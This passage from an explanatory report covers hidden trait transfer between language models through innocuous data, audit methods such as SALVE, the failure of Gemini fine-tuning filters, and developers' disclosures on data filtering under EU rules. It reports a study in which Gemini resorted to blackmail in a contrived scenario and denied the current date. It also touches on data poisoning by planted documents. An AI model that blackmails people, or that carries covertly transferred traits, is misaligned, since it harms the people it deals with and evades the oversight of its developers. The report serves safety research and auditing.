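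Newer results contradict part of this. Tang, Anand and Paulo (2026), in *Tracing Subliminal Learning Through Pretraining*, produced the effect while training all the parameters of a 160-million-parameter model. They also found it between models with different starting parameters, pretraining corpora, sizes and architectures, though it was usually much weaker. The table shows their results for number lists with Pythia models. For each pairing, it gives the share of students that favoured the teacher's animal more than every comparison student did, and the median increase in those students' probability of naming that animal.

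| Teacher and student | Students above all comparisons | Median increase in those students |
|---|---|---|
| Same model | 97% | 35.3 points |
| Same starting parameters, different order of training data | 47% | 6.0 points |
| Different starting parameters and order | 19% | 0.8 points |
| Different sizes | 18% | 1.9 points |

A shared starting point therefore helps transfer but is not necessary for it. The strongest transfers between different Pythia models often followed long training that also damaged the student's general language ability, so they may overstate how much transfer would happen in practice. In the OLMo family, where training did little damage of this kind, the median increase was 9.6 points when teacher and student were the same model and 2.5 points when they shared neither starting parameters nor corpus.

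Experiments that use lists of numbers may also understate the risk from ordinary prose. *Verbalizing Subliminal Learning Effects Using Text Optimization* (Hu, Koyejo and Potts, 2026) cites evidence that traits can pass between different models when the training text covers a broad range of subjects. A pretraining corpus does cover a broad range, but it also mixes text from many models with human writing, which may dilute any one teacher model's influence. Later training might also weaken an acquired trait. In the study of compassion for animals, training on 5,000 unrelated examples removed the effect of documents that had taught the trait openly.

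### Detecting what a reader cannot see

Some of the signal is simple enough for a program to measure. Tang and colleagues counted how often a biased teacher began its answers with each number, then replaced all the numbers in another set of lists with random draws at those frequencies. Training on these lists produced 40% to 92% of the original effect in Pythia models, but only 5% to 36% in OLMo models. Earlier studies of larger models found that shuffling the teacher's numbers removed most of the effect, so in those models the signal may depend more on the order of the numbers.

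Hu and colleagues developed a more general method, SALVE, which searches for an instruction that would make the model likely to write the suspect data. For an instruction s, the expected loss on the data equals a constant plus the Kullback–Leibler divergence between the model's outputs under the teacher's real instruction and under s. This divergence measures how much the two sets of probabilities differ and is zero when they are identical, so the real instruction gives the lowest possible loss.

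Because no program can try every possible instruction, SALVE first optimises a set of numbers that the model can use in place of a written one. It then has the model put these numbers into words and keeps the sentences that best fit the data. SALVE named the teacher's animal in 18 of 20 trials, while seven standard search methods never did. A program can therefore identify the origin of text that looks meaningless to a person.

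This is a promising audit for a suspicious dataset, but the main test used 10,000 examples from a single teacher model, and the auditors had access to that model. To audit a corpus of trillions of tokens this way, they would need to know which text to test and which model to test it with. *Subliminal Learning is Non-Semantic Distillation* (Hadley and Gultepe, 2026) suggests another possible audit. Hadley and Gultepe steered a teacher's internal activity and found that the gradients of the resulting text correlated with the steering direction. Standard checks of the text would have missed this signal.

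### Why removing examples did not fix Gemini

Google DeepMind found a related problem in data for a commercial model. *SFT drives Gemini's safety properties* (June 2026) traced most of Gemini's safety-relevant properties to the combination of pretraining and supervised fine-tuning, not to reinforcement learning. Removing the fine-tuning examples that displayed a bad trait was often surprisingly ineffective at removing the trait.

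Google DeepMind's *Why do naive SFT filters for safety properties fail* (June 2026) describes experiments on this question that used post-training data rather than a pretraining corpus. The researchers trained the pretrained version of Gemini 3 Flash on 10,000 prompts from OLMo 3's fine-tuning data. They kept the prompts the same but varied which model had written the answers.

The study examined three traits of Gemini, which sometimes denied that the year was 2026, resorted to blackmail in a contrived scenario, or expressed distress when a user repeatedly said it was wrong. The date confusion and the blackmail persisted when Gemini 3.1 Pro had written the answers, but not when other companies' models had. The distress depended on the prompts and hardly at all on which model wrote the answers.

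The researchers then looked for the examples responsible. For date confusion, they selected the 734 prompts where an answer mentioned a date. Dropping these prompts had almost no effect, but keeping them and replacing Gemini's answers with the OLMo dataset's removed the trait. The same happened for blackmail with the 540 prompts where an answer involved role-play. Using Gemini's answers for only 89 prompts from a safety dataset, and the OLMo dataset's answers for the rest, increased blackmail.

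One explanation is that the remaining Gemini answers contain versions of the trait too mild for a filter to detect. Another is that the model infers from those answers what sort of assistant it is supposed to be, then also produces the behaviour that was filtered out. In either case, removing the worst examples leaves evidence for the trait in the data, while good answers to the same prompts provide evidence against it.

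Google DeepMind counts the results as evidence against subliminal learning because Gemini 3.1 Pro and Gemini 3 Flash had different starting parameters. That argument is weaker now that Tang and colleagues have found transfer between models with different starting parameters. But the students were also less confused about dates than their teachers and more inclined to blackmail, which fits poorly with a simple transfer of traits.

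These experiments also show a limit of attribution. If any large enough group of Gemini's answers can produce a trait, each individual answer will appear unimportant.

### Recording who wrote a document

These findings strengthen the case for recording provenance. If a language model wrote a document, which model it was may matter more than what the document says. Software generated about two thirds of K2-Horizon's pretraining text. A developer who knows which model wrote each part can replace the text from a faulty model, an approach that worked for two of Gemini's traits when filtering failed. An auditor would also know from the record which model to use with a method like SALVE.

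The record should include the version of the model that wrote the text, the instructions it was given and the pretrained model it came from. If a developer uses a finished assistant to write text for further training of that same pretrained model, the conditions are close to those in which subliminal learning is strongest. Using a model from a different family would probably reduce the risk, although that model would have traits of its own.

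The traits a teacher model passes on depend on its own training data as well as its behavior. Tang and colleagues trained teachers to prefer bears, using documents that stated the preference either at the beginning or at the end. Both groups of teachers were about equally biased, but those that saw the statement at the beginning passed on much less of the preference. In this experiment, the student models learned from the teacher's probabilities for each token, which contain more information than finished text.

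Provenance records can miss problems too. Long and Paulo (2026), in *Instilling Behavior by Not Training on Specific Random Numbers*, report preliminary experiments without a teacher model. They trained models on lists from an ordinary random number generator, but left selected numbers out of the loss calculation. The choice of numbers changed which animal the models named as their favourite. A record of where the numbers came from would have shown nothing wrong, so developers should also record how the text was selected. This could matter for filters, since a model that decides which documents to keep also selects text. But Long and Paulo chose their numbers to produce the preference, which an ordinary filter doesn't do.

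A developer can record each web page's address and collection date, but often can't tell whether a person or a model wrote the text. These records wouldn't keep out 250 planted documents, but if someone later discovered one, the developer could check other pages from the same source.

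## Developers' disclosures: what is done to the corpora of released models

Most of the experiments described so far used models that researchers built for the purpose. Outsiders have to rely on what a company publishes to find out whether it uses any of these methods on the models it releases. The main sources are the system cards and technical reports that developers release with their models, and the training data summaries that European law now requires.

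### Statements in model documentation

Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1, two versions of one model, is over 200 pages long but covers the training data in one paragraph. Anthropic used public web pages, public and private datasets, and text generated by other models, and applied "several data cleaning and filtering methods, including deduplication and classification". The card doesn't say which categories the classifiers looked for, how much they removed or what effect this had. Classification could mean removing weapons-related text, as in the experiment by Chen and colleagues, or only discarding spam. Elsewhere in the card, Anthropic judges that the model could meaningfully help someone with a basic technical background make a known chemical or biological weapon, so any filtering was not enough to prevent this.

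OpenAI gives slightly more detail about gpt-oss, two models whose parameters it made public in August 2025. The *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025) states that OpenAI filtered the pretraining data for harmful content, "especially around hazardous biosecurity knowledge". The company reused the filters for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear content that it had built for an earlier model, GPT-4o. The card does not explain how the filters work or how much of the "trillions of tokens" they removed.

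Reflection released Beam, a 501-billion-parameter model, in November 2026. In the introduction to the *Beam Model Technical Report*, the company writes that it filtered out harmful content and personal information during pretraining. The detailed description covers only duplicates, personal data and sexual content, and Reflection leaves detection of individual harms to future training runs. Someone who read only the introduction might reasonably assume that the filters had targeted text about weapons.

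Reflection describes its quality filters much more precisely. Another model scored a random sample of several thousand documents in each subject area from 0 to 4, and the team calculated each filter's efficiency:

efficiency = (average score of the text kept − average score of all the text) / share of tokens removed.

A filter that removed 20% of the tokens and raised the average score from 2.0 to 2.3 would have an efficiency of 1.5, while removing text at random would have an efficiency of about zero. The team also found that a widely used set of quality rules would have removed 80% to 88% of the tokens in the team's selected web text on science, code and mathematics. Reflection reports no such figures for its safety filters. It could have produced them at least for sexual content, which is common enough to measure in a sample.

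StepFun's *Step 3.5 Flash* (2026) describes a model trained on 17.2 trillion tokens. To make training more efficient, StepFun put labels in front of its training text to indicate the source, the same basic technique as conditional pretraining. The technical report's table of contents lists no section on safety. StepFun could use similar labels to mark harmful text if it had a classifier to assign them.

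The table summarises what the developers disclosed about filtering, and includes OpenAI's older image generator DALL·E 2 for comparison.

| Model | What the developer removed or reduced | Amount | Effect on a trained model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5.1 | Duplicates; other categories not stated | Not stated | Not stated |
| gpt-oss | Harmful content, especially on biosecurity | Not stated | Not stated |
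| gpt-oss | Several biology datasets | About half | No clear loss of biology knowledge |
| Beam | Duplicates, personal data, sexual content | Exact duplicates: 245 billion pages cut to 97 billion; the rest not stated | Not stated |
| DALL·E 2 | Violent and sexual images | About 5% of the dataset | Less explicit output, but more bias |
| DALL·E 2 | Near-duplicate images | Almost a quarter | No copying of training images found |

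These documents suggest that filtering is common, but they aren't a survey of the industry. Developers also use "filtering" to mean very different things, from removing duplicates to removing knowledge of pathogens.

### OpenAI's test of reduced biology data

OpenAI published one measurement for gpt-oss, a comparison with its reasoning model o4-mini on biology. *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs* (Wallace, Watkins et al., 2025) discloses that the company also used several biology-related datasets at about half their usual rate for gpt-oss, but made no such reduction for o4-mini. The two models perform about equally well on general tests, so the researchers expected o4-mini to do better on biology. They first trained both models to stop refusing requests, so that refusals would not be mistaken for ignorance.

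The larger gpt-oss model did about as well on biology as its general ability would predict. Wallace and colleagues conclude that filtering "did not lead to easy wins". They also suggest, more hopefully, that an attacker may gain little by training gpt-oss on more biology text.

The comparison is much weaker evidence than the twin-model experiments, because gpt-oss and o4-mini differ in other ways that could have hidden the effect of the missing data. The intervention was also mild. A model that reads half of a large collection of biology papers can still learn most of what the papers have in common, whereas O'Brien and colleagues deleted every document that contained two of their listed terms. The result is therefore little help in judging whether thorough filtering would work on a model of this size.

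It also does not measure the effect of the weapons filters that OpenAI mentions in the model card. To do that, OpenAI would have to compare models trained with and without those filters. The hopeful interpretation also applies only to the kind of text that OpenAI reduced. If the filters removed rarer documents about pathogens, an attacker who had those documents might gain more from them.

### A filter's side effect in DALL·E 2

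OpenAI gave a much fuller account of its filtering in 2022. *DALL·E 2 pre-training mitigations* describes how the company removed violent and sexual images from hundreds of millions of captioned pictures. It first trained classifiers on a few hundred positive and negative examples for each category. People then labelled images the classifiers had flagged, which helped reduce false alarms. To find images the classifiers missed, the team searched for pictures that resembled known misses and had people label those too.

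OpenAI set the classifiers to favour recall over precision, because it is easier to teach a model something later than to make it forget. The filters removed about 5% of the dataset, and most of the removed images did not break the company's rules.

To test the filters, OpenAI trained two copies of GLIDE, an earlier image generator, one on filtered data and one on unfiltered data. The filtered model generally produced less explicit images, but it was more biased. When asked for "a ceo", the unfiltered model drew more men than women, and the filtered one drew men almost exclusively. OpenAI suspected that the dataset showed women in sexualised contexts more often than men, and that the classifiers might have been biased too.

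The team then counted words in the captions before and after filtering. The filters had reduced the frequency of "woman" by 14% and of "man" by 6%. The count took a few minutes, and no one had to look through the images.

OpenAI corrected the imbalance by giving some of the remaining images more weight in training. Suppose a dataset is half cats and half dogs, and a filter removes 50% of the cats and 75% of the dogs. Cats then make up two thirds of what is left. Doubling the weight of each dog picture restores the balance.

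To do this without choosing categories by hand, the team trained another classifier to guess whether an image came from the unfiltered or the filtered dataset, using equal numbers from each. The weight of an image is

P(unfiltered | image) / P(filtered | image).

In the example, dogs make up ½ of the unfiltered set and ⅓ of the filtered set, so each dog image gets a weight of ½ ÷ ⅓, or 1.5. Each cat image gets ½ ÷ ⅔, or 0.75. OpenAI deliberately used a weak classifier because one that had learned the filter's exact rule would give every remaining image the same weight, leaving the imbalance in place.

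After reweighting, the frequencies of "woman" and "man" in the captions were each within about 1% of their original values. When OpenAI trained its filtered model further with these weights, the model's output on the biased examples was much closer to that of the unfiltered model. Caption counts are only a proxy for what a model generates, and OpenAI ran the model comparison on GLIDE, not DALL·E 2. Reweighting cannot restore a group if the filter has removed every example of it.

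The team also measured the effect of removing near-duplicates. It gave an earlier model 50,000 prompts from the training set and found a few hundred cases in which the model had copied a training image. The team then removed the near-duplicates, almost a quarter of the dataset, trained a new model, and found no copies. Human evaluators slightly preferred the new model's images.

For DALL·E 3, OpenAI relaxed its broad filters and added more specific ones, such as one for hateful imagery. According to the *DALL·E 3 System Card*, this enlarged the training set and reduced the bias against images of women.

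Developers of language models could make the same checks, as Dodge and colleagues did for the C4 blocklist, but none of the language model documents described above reports such a check for a safety filter.

### The European template

The European Union's AI Act requires every provider of a general-purpose AI model to publish a "sufficiently detailed" summary of its training content. This includes providers who release their models openly. The European Commission's *Explanatory Notice and Template for the Public Summary of Training Content* (2025) sets out what the summary must contain. It covers all stages of training and has three sections:

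- **General information** identifies the provider and the model. The provider gives the amount of each type of data, such as text or images, by choosing one of three very broad ranges.
- **Data sources** lists large public datasets and describes web crawls, licensed data, user data and synthetic text. The provider must list the top 10% of website domains by the amount of content taken from them. For smaller companies, the requirement is the top 5% or the top 1,000 domains.
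- **Data processing** describes the steps taken to comply with copyright law and remove illegal content.

The summary doesn't have to give the exact mix of sources or list individual works. Providers can describe licensed data and some private datasets in general terms because the Commission wanted to protect trade secrets.

The template was not designed to assess safety filters. Its section on illegal content doesn't require developers to disclose whether they removed papers on how a virus spreads, because such papers are usually legal to publish. Developers also don't have to report a filter's precision, recall or effect on the model.

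The summary's section on synthetic data is more useful for safety. Providers must name any model on the European market that generated training text, and give some information about other models they used. Traits can pass between models through text that looks harmless, so these disclosures could help a researcher decide which models to compare. But the summary doesn't have to show which model wrote which document, as an internal record could.

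The duty to publish took effect on 2 August 2025, and the EU's AI Office has been able to enforce it since 2 August 2026, according to *Just in time* by the law firm Slaughter and May. Providers of models already on the market in August 2025 have until August 2027 to comply. Open Future's *A Step Forward, But Not Far Enough* criticises this grace period because a company could delay publication by presenting a new model as an update of an old one. Fines can reach 3% of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

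The AI Office can check whether a provider has filled in the template correctly, but it won't check whether the provider used particular works. A provider's account of its filters could therefore satisfy the template even if no one has tested the filters.

A similar California law requires developers of generative AI to post high-level summaries of their datasets. *The Limits of AI Data Transparency Policy* (2026) compares the aims of such laws to those of nutrition labels. In their first filings, OpenAI and Anthropic described their training data broadly, without details of particular datasets, according to PYMNTS's *AI Developers Avoid Details in Initial Training Data Disclosures Under California Statute* (2026).

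### How the published summaries compare

Large developers were slow to comply with the European rule. *How Big AI Developers Are Skirting a Mandate for Training Data Transparency*, a March 2026 article on the website Tech Policy Press, reported that OpenAI, Google and xAI had published no summaries in the required form. Many summaries have appeared since. By early December, *GPAI Training Transparency*, a scoreboard from the AI Accountability Lab in Dublin, listed 80. It also listed 46 models, including gpt-oss, that appeared to need a summary but had none that the lab could find.

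AIAL grades each summary from A+ to F for transparency and for usefulness to people trying to exercise their rights. The table gives a selection.

| Model | Developer | Transparency | Usefulness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Baguettotron and Monad | Pleias | A+ | A+ |
| Apertus | Swiss AI Initiative | A | A+ |
| Nemotron 3 and 3.5 | Nvidia | B | C+ |
| Gemini 3 Pro | Google | C+ | C |
| GPT-6 Astra | OpenAI | C+ | D+ |
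| Claude Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1 | Anthropic | C | D+ |
| Muse Spark | Meta | C | D+ |
| DeepSeek-V4 | DeepSeek | D+ | D+ |

The best grades mostly went to small companies and public projects. Some of these, like Apertus, set out to be open about their data, so they had less reason to withhold details. Their grades show that a developer can fill in the template well, but a good grade doesn't mean the data is safer, because AIAL assesses the summary and not the corpus.

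AIAL's *Enforcement day is here! 39 public summaries assessed, 20 still missing* (2026) explains many of the low grades. Most providers acknowledged using Common Crawl but did not give the version, so nobody could look up which pages it contained. No provider listed the websites it crawled, although the template calls for them. Google covered a family of models in one document despite significant differences between them.

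Developers often described their filters vaguely. Microsoft wrote that it "may use" a method to filter illegal content, which leaves open whether it did so for the model in question. The section on illegal content in xAI's summary for Grok did not mention removing child sexual abuse material, so readers can't tell from the summary whether xAI removed it.

### Reasons for secrecy and the critics' answer

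Stella Biderman, who helped to document the Pile, told Fortune (*Worried AI could teach people to build bioweapons*, 2025) that companies hide the details of pretraining for competitive reasons and because of copyright concerns. She said they have the resources to filter dangerous knowledge, but "who knows if they do it".

The competitive concern is plausible, since the choice of training data strongly affects a model's capabilities. The legal concern is also real. The Law Society of Ireland's *AI models must now set out training-data provenance* warns that disclosing sources could expose providers to legal claims. Copyright owners have to prove that a company used their works, which is harder when the company publishes little about its data.

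Publishing the details of a safety filter carries a different risk. A blocklist shows an attacker which words to avoid when planting documents. A list of removed documents would be worse, because it would identify the text needed to restore the missing knowledge, as in the protein experiments.

Open Future (2024), a European think tank, accepts that trade secrets matter but argues that they should not be a "blanket justification" for withholding information when there are legitimate reasons to publish it. It adds that outsiders need information about the data to audit models. A year later, in *5 + 3 + 3 = 0 transparency*, Open Future complained that the official template accepts broad ranges where precise figures are needed, and that major providers were not meeting even this standard.

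The critics have a good case on safety filters, because a developer can publish a filter's results without publishing the material it removed. OpenAI reported how DALL·E 2's filters changed the frequency of two words without releasing any of the removed images. A language model developer could state what share of the corpus each filter removed and how many documents in a random sample of the removed text were harmless. Neither figure would help an attacker much or reveal which books the company had used.

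Outsiders would still have to trust the figures. In August 2026, Anthropic published a review of its risk report that it had asked a Claude model to write. The model had access to internal messages, documents and code. According to The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off*, the review includes the criticism that a mechanism for excluding data had failed repeatedly and that some tests had leaked into the training data. An outside reader could not have discovered these problems from a system card. An independent auditor with similar access could check whether a filter ran as described and keep the blocklist confidential.

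The most informative result would be a comparison of two small models trained with and without the filter the developer actually used. It would show whether the filter removes any knowledge, though it would not settle how the filter affects a much larger model. OpenAI reports that the larger gpt-oss model took 2.1 million processor-hours to train. Training a pair of test models like those in *Deep Ignorance* would have added about 1.5% to that total.
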